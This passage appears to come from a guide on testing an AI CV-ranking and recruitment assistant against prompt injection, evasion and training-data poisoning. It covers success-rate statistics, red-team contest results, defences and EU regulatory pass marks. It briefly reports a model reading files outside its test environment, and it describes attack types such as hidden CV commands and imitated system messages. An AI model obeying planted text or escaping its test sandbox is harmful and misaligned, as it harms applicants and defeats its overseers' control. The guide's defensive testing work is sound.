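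attack success rate = attempts that cause a forbidden outcome ÷ all attempts

Testers should report the attack success rate together with the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes correctly when nobody is attacking. For example, a filter that rejected every CV containing the word "ranked" would lower the attack success rate by stopping some commands, but it would also reject applicants who wrote that they ranked first in their class. Only the second measure would include those wrongful rejections.

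Testers should also record whether the system still completes its ordinary task during an attack. An assistant that stops screening whenever a CV looks suspicious has not followed the attacker's instructions, but any applicant could delay the screening by submitting such a CV.

### A test procedure

For the planned assistant, the work could go as follows:

1. **List the untrusted sources.** These include CVs, cover letters, applicants' emails and any portfolio website the assistant opens. File names and document properties count too, if the text extractor passes them on.
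2. **Define forbidden outcomes** that software can recognise. For example, a weak candidate reaches the interview range, the assistant sends an invitation that no recruiter approved, or it reveals another applicant's details.
3. **Build the tasks.** Each combines an ordinary job, such as finding a free hour for an interview, with a place for planted text. The engineers first run it with nothing planted.
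4. **Run known attacks**, which are cheap and catch the worst weaknesses.
5. **Run adaptive attacks**, written by people who know the defences and can revise their text after every failure. They develop the attacks on some tasks and measure them on others.
6. **Repeat each attack**, because the same input can produce different outputs.
7. **Score the results with software**, and have people check a sample of the successes and the failures.

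The test should include several known types of attack. In the planted text, an attacker may imitate a system message or the model's own reasoning, claim that the conversation is a simulation, or threaten the model with a penalty. A subtler attacker may present the harmful step as something the user's task requires, so the text contains no obvious attempt to override anyone's instructions.

Scoring is simple when the outcome is an action. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used a program to check whether an agent had taken the forbidden action. A second judge scored the agent's written reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it revealed the attack, and passed only replies that scored above 7 on every criterion. The researchers chose that threshold from experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on their own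 data.

Automated judges of text can be fooled in the same ways as the models they judge, so *The Attacker Moves Second* checked every successful attack by hand. The company can avoid most of this problem in the ranking test, because a program can read a candidate's position from the list.

### How much adaptive attacks and repetition matter

The government study shows how misleading step 4 can be without step 5. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

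The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model using a random subset of the office tasks, and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system. The model is now old, but testing only the existing attacks would have underestimated the attack success rate by a factor of about seven.

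Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate across five tasks that an attacker might set, from 57% for a single attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

Those averages combine tasks with very different consequences. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. The company should report each forbidden outcome separately, because an attack that reveals other applicants' data 2% of the time could be worse than one that moves a CV up a few places 20% of the time.

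Defences show the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve defences tested, although the original tests of most of these defences had found rates close to zero. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored how well they worked, and used the best ones to write the next batch.

People were still better than software at breaking defences. In a contest with more than 500 participants, humans beat every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 69% for an automated search. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since there were hundreds of them and only one program, but a company that tests only with software would miss attacks.

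### What public competitions have found

The security firm Gray Swan recruits hundreds of attackers, which few companies can do, through public contests with cash prizes. One contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), covered a wide range of misbehaviour, including misinformation and malicious code. A later series focuses on indirect prompt injection, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers as partners. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held it six times, from the last quarter of 2025 to August 2026, and has added a three-week challenge against agents as companies deploy them.

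Dziemian and colleagues analysed the first large contest in this series. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through an ordinary job, and participants could write text in only one place that an outsider might control, such as an email or a code comment. An attack succeeded if the agent took the harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

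Every model failed at least once. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were easier to hijack (4.8%) than those that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

The 0.5% is the success rate across all attempts, including beginners' rough first tries, so it understates how often a good attack works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. A low rate in the contest therefore means that working attacks were hard to find, but an attack that has worked once is fairly dependable.

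Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to work, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. However, the rates understate how often models took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, but roughly half of these did not count because the reply failed the other criteria. In the ranking system, an attacker needs no extra step to conceal the attack, because recruiters see a list of names and no explanation.

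The reruns also showed that attacks that beat stronger models make better test material. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 95 attacks released to the public all beat Qwen but failed against every closed model. An engineer who ran only those could get a reassuring result from a system that the stronger attacks would defeat. Researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full set.

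A model's general ability is a poor predictor of its resistance to these attacks. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between scores on a science test and attack success, which could easily have been due to chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that buyers should compare models on security directly.

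### Reading the figures in system cards

Many system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, now include results for prompt injection. VentureBeat reported the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) summarised those for Claude Fable 5 in June. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor.

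| Model | Test | What the percentage counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Successes in 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | Success on a single attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | Success by the 200th attempt | 57.1% |
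| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | Probably an average over 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | Probably an average over 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
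| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |

Only rows from the same test, counted in the same way, can be compared. Fable 5 resisted injected instructions in code better than Opus 4.8, and Astra did better than Sol on both of OpenAI's tests. The table does not show whether Fable 5 is safer than Astra, because the attackers, tasks and counting rules all differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Astra both have a figure of 8.5%, for example, but Gemini's was the worst result in the 2025 contest and counted single attempts, many of them clumsy. Astra's is a good result because it was measured against selected attacks with 15 chances to work.

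The first four rows also show how much the results depend on the setting. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 0% of the time when it wrote code, but when it operated a screen, an attacker given 200 tries succeeded more than half the time. The coding result is therefore no use to a company that plans to let its assistant fill in web forms.

Attack success fell about eighteenfold in OpenAI's first test and threefold in its second. Some of the difference may come from the counting, but a more worrying explanation is that Astra may have become especially good at resisting GPT-Red, the automated attacker OpenAI used both to train the model and in its own test. Gray Swan's attacks come from outside OpenAI and are better evidence, though they are not adaptive. They date from contests up to April 2026, and OpenAI released Astra in September, so nobody wrote them with Astra in mind.

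Results for one model family are also hard to compare over the years because developers change their tests. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores, and Anthropic relied partly on a new benchmark to claim that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark, but Astra's results did not appear until three months later.

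Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 has a separate section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, eleven weeks after the one for Astra. A company that buys access to a model should use the card for the exact version it runs. No card is enough for the ranking system, because the engineers changed the downloaded model by training it on past applications.

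### Training and filters

The most direct defence is to train the model to ignore instructions in material it is only meant to read. The results depend heavily on how developers choose the training attacks. In AgentDojo's fixed test, 2% of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on prepared examples of injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search for attacks raised the success rate to 96%.

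The same thing happened with image classifiers, which became robust only when developers searched for fresh attacks throughout training. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red is closer to that method and may explain part of Astra's improvement. Such training makes successful attacks much rarer but does not rule them out. In Gray Swan's test, an attacker with 15 attempts still had an estimated 8.5% chance, averaged over the scenarios, of hijacking Astra at least once.

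An easier option is to change the prompt, for example by repeating the company's instructions after the CV. This reduced attack success to as little as 1% in a fixed test, but an adaptive search raised it back above 95%.

An input filter is a second, usually smaller model that checks text for commands before the main model reads it. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested four filters against adaptive attacks, which beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The attacks received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a job applicant would not. Filters can still stop careless attackers, and most applicants who paste in a command from the internet probably are careless. But a stricter filter raises more false alarms. In recruitment, it could flag someone applying for a security job who describes their work on prompt injection.

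The company could filter invisible text better by comparing the words the extractor finds with those visible on the page and deleting any that aren't visible, without judging what they mean. This filter would miss a command in ordinary black type on page four, although a recruiter who opened the file could see it.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Training and filters make it less likely that a model will obey planted text. Another approach accepts that it may obey and restricts what can happen next. For the planned assistant, the engineers could divide the work like this:

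1. One model sees the recruiter's request but no applications, and writes the list of steps. For "invite the best five", the steps are to sort the scores, take the first five and send each person the standard invitation.
2. A second model reads one application at a time. It has no tools and can return only a completed form, with fields such as years of experience and a list of qualifications from a fixed set.
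3. Ordinary code checks the form, calculates a score and carries out the steps. It takes each email address from the applicant's account, so the second model cannot choose a recipient.

A hidden command reaches only the second model. If that model obeys completely, it can fill in the form wrongly, but it cannot add a step, email a stranger or attach another applicant's file. The score of applicant j is

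score of j = h( form from j's CV, job description )

and no other applicant's CV appears on the right-hand side. Nothing that applicant i writes can therefore lower j's score, although i could still overtake j. This holds for every possible text, including attacks that nobody has invented, because it follows from how the engineers connected the parts and not from how the model behaves. There is no such guarantee when a model reads ten CVs in one prompt, as in the experiment by Baxi and colleagues, because a command in one CV can affect how the model treats the other nine.

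The guarantee does not prevent an applicant from inflating their own score. An assistant that books interviews can do its job without letting a CV choose whom it emails, but a ranking model has to judge applicants by what they wrote. *The Attacker Moves Second* shows the difficulty with an attack that redefined what the model's answer categories meant but kept the answer format, so the output looked normal. The company still has to test for self-promotion by attacking the system and counting how many attacks succeed.

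The restrictions also make the assistant less useful. Suppose an applicant writes that they can only attend after 3 p.m. because of medical treatment. An unrestricted assistant would book a later time, but the restricted one could do so only if the form had a field for it. Experience that fits none of the fields is lost, which is likely to hurt people who have changed careers. Engineers must also program each new kind of task or leave it to a recruiter.

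The company can measure how much the restrictions reduce the assistant's usefulness by running the same ordinary tasks with and without them. If the unrestricted assistant completes 90 out of 100 tasks and the restricted one 78, recruiters would have to do 12 more tasks in every 100 themselves. The guarantee may well be worth that extra work for an assistant with access to every applicant's personal data.

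A free-text summary in the form can defeat the design. If a model that can send email later reads the summary, a command in the CV can reach the email tool through it. A tester should trace every route by which an applicant's words can reach a model with tools, which can be done by inspecting the program's structure without running any attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind because a single attack template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. But their contest tested models, so it provides no evidence of how well particular designs work.

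### Testing CVs with hidden commands

Some job applicants try to command automated screeners. Zhang and colleagues found explicit commands in about 0.07% of the real CVs they searched. At that rate, a company with 5,000 applications a year would receive three or four such CVs. The researchers counted only hidden text, so any visible commands would add to the total.

The engineers need to know whether the model obeys such a command or just reacts to the extra words. They can take a few hundred CVs that recruiters rejected and make four versions of each:

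- the original;
- one with a hidden command to rank the candidate first;
- one with an ordinary sentence of the same length in the same place;
- one with a hidden command to rank the candidate last.

If the second version's score rises and the fourth's falls, the model is following instructions. If both scores rise by the same amount, the model is probably responding to confident language or to words such as "candidate" and "rank", and the problem is of the same kind as padding and synonyms. The distinction matters for the company's model because training on past decisions may have turned it into a scorer that no longer follows instructions as a chatbot does. Commands that work on chatbots could then fail on it, while an unremarkable phrase from the archive could work very well.

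The tests should use complete files and put the command in several places, both visible and hidden. They should include attacks that open with harmless material, such as a job application, before turning to commands. Nine participants in Gray Swan's contest submitted successful attacks of this type, which worked on nine models. The adaptive testers should also have the model's files, since the base model is public.

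A system that ranks CVs needs repeated testing even though an applicant usually gets one attempt per vacancy, because a working command in a CV template is tried again each time somebody downloads and submits the template. These applicants may not know the command is there, so when the system finds a command, it should remove the text, rank the rest of the CV and show the recruiter what it removed.

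## Deciding how much testing is enough and what counts as a pass

The tests described so far all produce a count, such as 36 successful attacks on 400 CVs. Somebody then has to decide whether that count is low enough to release the system, and whether the testers tried hard enough for the count to be meaningful.

### What a clean result can show

Suppose the engineers make 300 attacks on the ranking system and none succeeds. Let p be the chance that a single attack succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

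(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, p is 0.99%, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. That probability would also depend on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

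p ≈ 3/n

A limit of 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A test with no successes in 300 attempts cannot rule out such an attack.

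A test that allows no successful attacks needs fewer attempts, but it can fail systems that are well within the limit. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than a 1% limit, would still fail the 300-attempt test about one time in four. A larger test can allow a few successes and still support the same limit.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed for a 1% limit | Attempts needed for a 0.1% limit |
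|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 474 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 4 | 915 | 9,150 |

With 915 attempts and four successes allowed, the same system would pass more than 99% of the time.

### When attempts are not independent

Thirty attacks on each of ten CVs make 300 attempts, but the engineers have examined only ten CVs. If no attack succeeds, the upper limit on the share of CVs vulnerable to these attacks is 26%, not the 1% that testing 300 different CVs would give.

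Differences between cases also affect the accuracy of the repeated-attempt formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from the 4.7% rate, the formula would predict 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why such gaps appear. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. An average over many problems can improve much more slowly, because the hardest ones hold out. The correct calculation averages the failures over all cases:

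chance of at least one success = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

where pᵢ is the success rate on case i. If half the cases have a rate of 2% and the other half are immune, the average rate is 1%, but 100 attempts succeed in only 43% of cases instead of 63%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and uses it to estimate the risk from a large number of attempts. The estimate depends on how well the curve fits the rarest successes, and a small test gives the least information about those. One of the models in the 2025 paper did not follow the usual pattern, so the company should, where practical, measure success at the number of attempts it cares about.

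### An attacker who learns

All these calculations assume that the test attacks and the attacks that arrive after release are random draws from the same fixed population. If ten of 10,000 possible wordings of a hidden command work, the success rate is 0.1%, and 300 random draws would miss all ten about three times in four. But an applicant who finds one of the ten can use it every time and pass it on to others. Attackers who learn which wordings work can therefore succeed more often than the upper limit, which applies to the average wording.

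Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against several models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Without additional safeguards, 2.68% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts succeeded in the same scenarios. The first figure had very little sampling error because it came from about 8,000 attempts, but it did not predict the second. Both attackers had trained on the scenarios used in the test, which Anthropic considers more permissive than real conditions.

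In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that do well against fixed attacks also did much worse when the attacker could watch the results and revise the text. These adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. They were tested on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, because running every attack on every case would have taken too many resources. The 50% figure is therefore evidence of a weakness, but not an estimate of how often attacks would succeed overall.

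### Making the result more informative

No sample size corrects for an attacker who learns, but better test design partly does.

**The company should report the testers' effort alongside their results.** "No successful attacks" is much less informative than "two testers with the model's files and the filter's rules worked for five days each, and the first success came after 31 hours". The company can compare those 31 hours with what an undeserved interview is worth to an applicant, or what a trick that agencies can sell is worth to them. It should also report how often attacks succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

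**Tests should use adaptive attackers.** *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups with a language model that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets in its instructions. The setup that used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had been independent, that would put an upper limit of 0.02% on the leak rate. But they came from one program that adjusted its attacks after each failure, so the result is better read as a large number of failed attempts than as a limit on the leak rate.

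**Bring in fresh testers.** Two teams that work separately can also give a rough idea of what both have missed. If one finds 12 working tricks, the other finds 10, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is

12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

The teams have found 18 different tricks, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. This kind of estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy tricks first.

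**Some test attacks should be held back** from the engineers who build the defences. Holding back whole families, such as all the commands that imitate system messages, is best because random variants of attacks the engineers already know would make the test too easy. Once the engineers have used a held-out attack to repair the system, it becomes an ordinary regression test, and the next release needs new held-out attacks.

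### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark should start with harm. If the company expects N attempts a year and will accept at most H harmful outcomes on average, the success rate p has to satisfy

p ≤ H/N

If even one occurrence of an outcome would be unacceptable, the company can choose q, the largest yearly chance of that outcome it will tolerate. When q is small, the limit is approximately q/N.

In the ranking system, the main harm is that a weak candidate takes an interview from a stronger one. With 5,000 applications and about 500 interviews a year, the company might tolerate two undeserved interviews a year from each of three threats, or roughly 1% of all interviews. The exposure estimates below are invented but draw on the threat model.

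| Threat | Exposure in a year | Pass mark | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | An agency has planted 50 CVs and sells its certificate to 40 weak candidates | The certificate adds at most 5 percentage points to a weak CV's chance of an interview | All of 29 retrained models meet the mark |
| Evasion | 100 weak candidates use padding, synonyms or unusual layouts | At most 2% of weak CVs rise into the interview range | At most 3 successes on 400 CVs |
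| Hidden commands | 50 weak candidates download the same CV template | The most effective command lifts at most 4% of weak CVs | At most 9 successes on 400 CVs |

The poisoning test needs 29 models because results vary between training runs. If all five models in the earlier experiment had passed, as many as 45% of future retrainings could still fail. If all 29 pass, that upper limit falls below 10%. At an hour each, the 29 runs take little more than a day.

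For evasion, as with robust accuracy, the attacker succeeds if a single change to a CV works. The software searches for these changes more effectively than most applicants do, which partly makes up for the tricks it will miss.

The pass mark for hidden commands applies to the most effective command because many applicants can use the same template containing it. Testers should identify that command on one set of CVs and measure its effect on a separate set of 400. Otherwise they may choose a command that happened to suit the first set.

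Exposure is the least certain number in the table. If 500 weak candidates used evasion instead of 100, the same tolerance would require a success rate of at most 0.4%, and the engineers would need to test 750 CVs without one successful evasion.

The planned assistant, which would read applications and send email, needs a stricter pass mark for attacks that try to make it reveal another applicant's details. If the company expects 20 attempts a year and accepts a 1% yearly chance of a disclosure, each attempt can have at most a 0.05% chance of success. Establishing this would take about 6,000 attempts without a success, and skilled testers cannot write that many different attacks at a reasonable cost. The company should therefore rely on the assistant's restricted design to meet this mark, and use testing to look for routes the engineers overlooked.

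### Fixing the mark before the results

The Act requires providers to define metrics and thresholds before testing. The draft CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity standard also covers risk acceptance before measures and tests. A dated plan should record the thresholds, the number of test cases, the testers' time and access, and the rule for stopping. It should also define a successful attack, because someone may later want to exclude inconvenient attacks as unrealistic.

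Repeated testing can defeat even a good plan. Suppose a system's true success rate is exactly at the limit, so that it has a 5% chance of passing. If the engineers make small, useless changes and test ten versions on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

After a failure, the engineers may change the system but not the pass mark. The company should keep a record of failed versions and show it to whoever approves the release.

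### The dispute over fixed thresholds

An assessor's job would be easier if the law set the pass mark, because providers can otherwise choose very different limits and call each of them "appropriate", the word used in Article 15. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies for concrete, verifiable specifications, and Article 15(2) calls for benchmarks and measurement methods. Both give some support to the case for a numerical pass mark, though a benchmark need not include one.

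Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that robustness depends too much on context for general standards to be enough. They compare two medical systems that use the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer system against deliberate attacks. They trained the tuberculosis system on X-rays from China and tested it on American ones as well. An attack success rate is a central measure for the kidney cancer test but doesn't apply to the tuberculosis test.

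Tamponi and colleagues also warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Results from the two Gray Swan attackers illustrate this. Under a legal limit of 5%, Opus 5 would have passed against the first attacker and failed against the second, although the model had not changed. The models' ranking changed too. Opus 5 did better than Claude Fable 5 against the first attacker (2.68% versus 9.70%) and slightly worse against the second (90.93% versus 86.87%).

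But Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles, more specific ones for each domain, and a repository of tests that experts keep up to date, so that each provider isn't left to decide alone. A recruitment standard could then set a pass mark for tests with hidden text, to be revised when attacks improve. However, somebody would have to write and maintain such a standard for every high-risk use, and the general standards are already late.

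Legal scholars have also considered how much risk may remain after safeguards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, criticised the draft's demand that providers reduce this risk "as far as possible". They considered it unworkable, especially if regulators read it narrowly, and preferred a reasonableness test. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, similarly reads the final Act as requiring providers to keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Safety engineers call this principle "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, the standard for acceptable risk also becomes stricter as the state of the art improves.

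If Teichmann is right, a pass mark is an upper limit, and a company that meets it must still make cheap improvements. A ranking system that meets the 2% limit would still need a filter for invisible text if the filter took a few days to build and cut the rate to 0.5%. This is an interpretation, however, and Teichmann quotes the final Act as requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", which doesn't mention cost. The company therefore shouldn't rely on expense alone to justify leaving a known weakness unfixed.

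### Schemes with and without numbers

China's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services, TC260-003, set numerical thresholds for training data. Providers must reject a data source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. They must also manually check at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and at least 96% of those must be acceptable. An inspector can verify this easily, but the rule is about unlawful content and would do little against a backdoor. If an attacker planted 250 documents among ten million, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 10% chance of containing any of them. Even then, the collection could pass, because the rule allows up to 160 unacceptable items in the sample.

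Germany's MISSION KI standard starts from the use case instead. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced the voluntary standard and an online testing portal in November. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, providers first analyse how much protection their system needs, then rate the system against a catalogue of requirements and document the evidence. The scheme covers systems below the Act's high-risk threshold, so the job-application company could follow the procedure but not use it to show compliance with the Act.

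Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* distinguishes checking that a robustness test report exists, which has a yes-or-no answer, from judging whether the testing was thorough and the thresholds suit the intended use. This distinction suggests a compromise in the dispute over fixed thresholds. Regulators could set minimum standards for the evidence, including the confidence level, the number of cases and the days of adaptive testing, and let the permitted success rate depend on the harm. Two employers could still choose different limits, but an assessor could compare their results.

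### Who should test, and with what access

Testers who have access to the model's parameters (white-box access) usually find the strongest attacks on image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that this advantage is less clear with language models, because a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. Against one defence based on an optimised prompt, a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and an attack that learned from scores for its previous attempts succeeded 98% of the time. The researchers generally recommend methods that work directly on text. In their contest, human participants found 265 successful attacks on one prompt-based defence and 178 on another.

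Parameters are still essential for other tests, such as most searches for backdoors. Testers may also need internal logs to know what they have tested. In the first Gray Swan test, a safety classifier diverted about 95% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were on diverted requests. A tester who saw only the answers would have attributed those successes to Fable 5.1.

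Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable despite these logs, however. In the second test, it answered 2,826 requests directly and no attack on these succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.1%. But they came from at most 40 scenarios, so the upper limit on the share of vulnerable scenarios is at least about 7%. Gray Swan had also trained the first attacker against earlier Claude models, not Fable 5.1.

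Outside testers find problems that internal ones miss. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. The partner who found this then discovered that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Outside testers also make mistakes. One of them, Gray Swan, found that it had mislabelled some of its earlier results for Anthropic because a changed default setting had switched on the models' extended reasoning.

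Testers should examine the system with and without its safeguards. Anthropic now requires external evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on, which shows more accurately what users will encounter but can hide a weakness that reappears when someone changes or bypasses a classifier. Against the stronger attacker, an additional safeguard that checks incoming material for injected instructions reduced successful attempts on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. The 18.21% figure is more relevant to users of that product, and the 90.93% figure to companies that build their own safeguards around the model.

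The engineers can run the white-box and poisoning tests on the ranking system themselves because they have the archive and the training code. The company should then hire two outside testers. One gets only the upload form and a job description, as a real applicant would, to show how far an ordinary person can get. The other gets the model's files, the filter's rules and a score after each attempt, and looks for the worst case. Neither tester's fee should depend on the result, and both should report to the person who approves the release, not to the head of the development team.

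## Making the case for release and keeping it valid

After testing, the company must use its counts of successful attacks, scan results and access logs to argue that the ranking system is fit for release. Safety engineers set out such an argument in an assurance case. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of the term from an international standard, which describes a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports a top-level claim.

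### An assurance case for the ranking system

The case for release starts with a top claim about what is acceptable, for which use and under which conditions. An argument breaks that claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can support each. The case also includes its assumptions and remaining doubts. A folder of test reports lacks the argument, so it can show that 2 of 400 attacks succeeded but not why 400 attacks of that kind were enough.

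For the ranking system, the top claim could be "The system is acceptable for ordering applications that recruiters then read, against the attackers in our current threat model, until the next retraining or any other change on our retest list." This claim would not cover automatic rejection, because no recruiter would read the rejected applications.

The table shows three branches beneath that claim. The results are invented, and the limits are the pass marks set earlier.

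| Branch and claim | Evidence | Stated doubt | Where a reviewer should attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoning:** 50 planted CVs add at most 5 percentage points to a weak CV's chance of an interview | All 29 retrained models met the limit; the base model's signature is valid and two scans found no trigger | The engineers planted only certificates, and no scan can rule out a backdoor | Ask why the dose is 50 and not 200; plant a writing style instead of a certificate |
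| **Evasion:** at most 2% of weak CVs rise into the interview range | 2 successes on 400 CVs | The search may miss changes that work only in combination | Look for tricks missing from the permitted changes; ask which cases the testers excluded |
| **Hidden instructions:** the most effective command lifts at most 4% of weak CVs | 6 successes on 400 CVs | An outsider may find a better command | Give a new tester the model's files and a week |

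A reviewer should also challenge the inference from the three branches to the top claim. All three could be true while the top claim is false, because an applicant can combine padding with a command. The poisoning branch covers agencies but omits a recruiter who quietly reverses old decisions. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this weakness, and that dividing a broad concern into measurable goals can lose part of it.

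Confidence also falls when claims are combined. If three separate limits each have 95% confidence, we can only be sure of at least 85% confidence that all three hold at once. It is simpler to check whether the hash of the model in the test report matches that of the model the company is about to release.

### Claiming that attacks are not relevant

An assurance case can also argue that a system doesn't need adversarial robustness. Schnitzer and colleagues do this for a driverless regional train. Their method lists AI-related concerns, breaks each into goals, and gives each goal a requirement that the evidence either meets or fails. They apply it to a model that marks which pixels in a camera image show the track.

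The model's measured performance must reach a threshold when the weather is bad, the light is poor or the lens is dirty. For deliberate attacks, a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways must instead approve a written argument that robustness is unnecessary.

The first of their two reasons is that the project's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such an attack as negligibly small. This could be sound, because putting an obstacle on the line is an easier way to stop a train than designing a picture to fool its camera. But CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard for the AI Act, treats risk as a combination of probability and severity. A derailment could kill many people, so the "negligibly small" rating needs to be supported by an estimate, or at least by a comparison with easier forms of sabotage.

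Their second and much weaker reason is that even academics question the benefit of testing for such attacks and hardening models against them. The 2017 paper they cite is about how to evaluate robustness. An attack is no less likely or harmful because a model is hard to defend, and the same reasoning would exempt every system from testing.

The approval rule also has a gap, because it doesn't require a security specialist on the team. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that independent experts approve choices about model design, but they don't ask for independence for this approval.

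The claim is sound when nobody would gain from an attack, or when the people who would gain cannot reach the data. Suppose the company also uses a model to predict how many applications will arrive next month, so that it can plan recruiters' holidays. An applicant could distort the forecast by applying twice but has no reason to. But this argument covers only forged applications, so the engineers should still check where the model file came from.

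An absence of incidents doesn't justify excluding an attack if the company never looked for any. The company couldn't exclude hidden text for the ranking system, since Zhang and colleagues found it in about 1% of real CVs. It can still exclude altered photographs while its system reads only text, but it should record the fact that each exclusion depends on. If it later adds a model that reads scanned pages as images, the engineers will know that this exclusion no longer holds.

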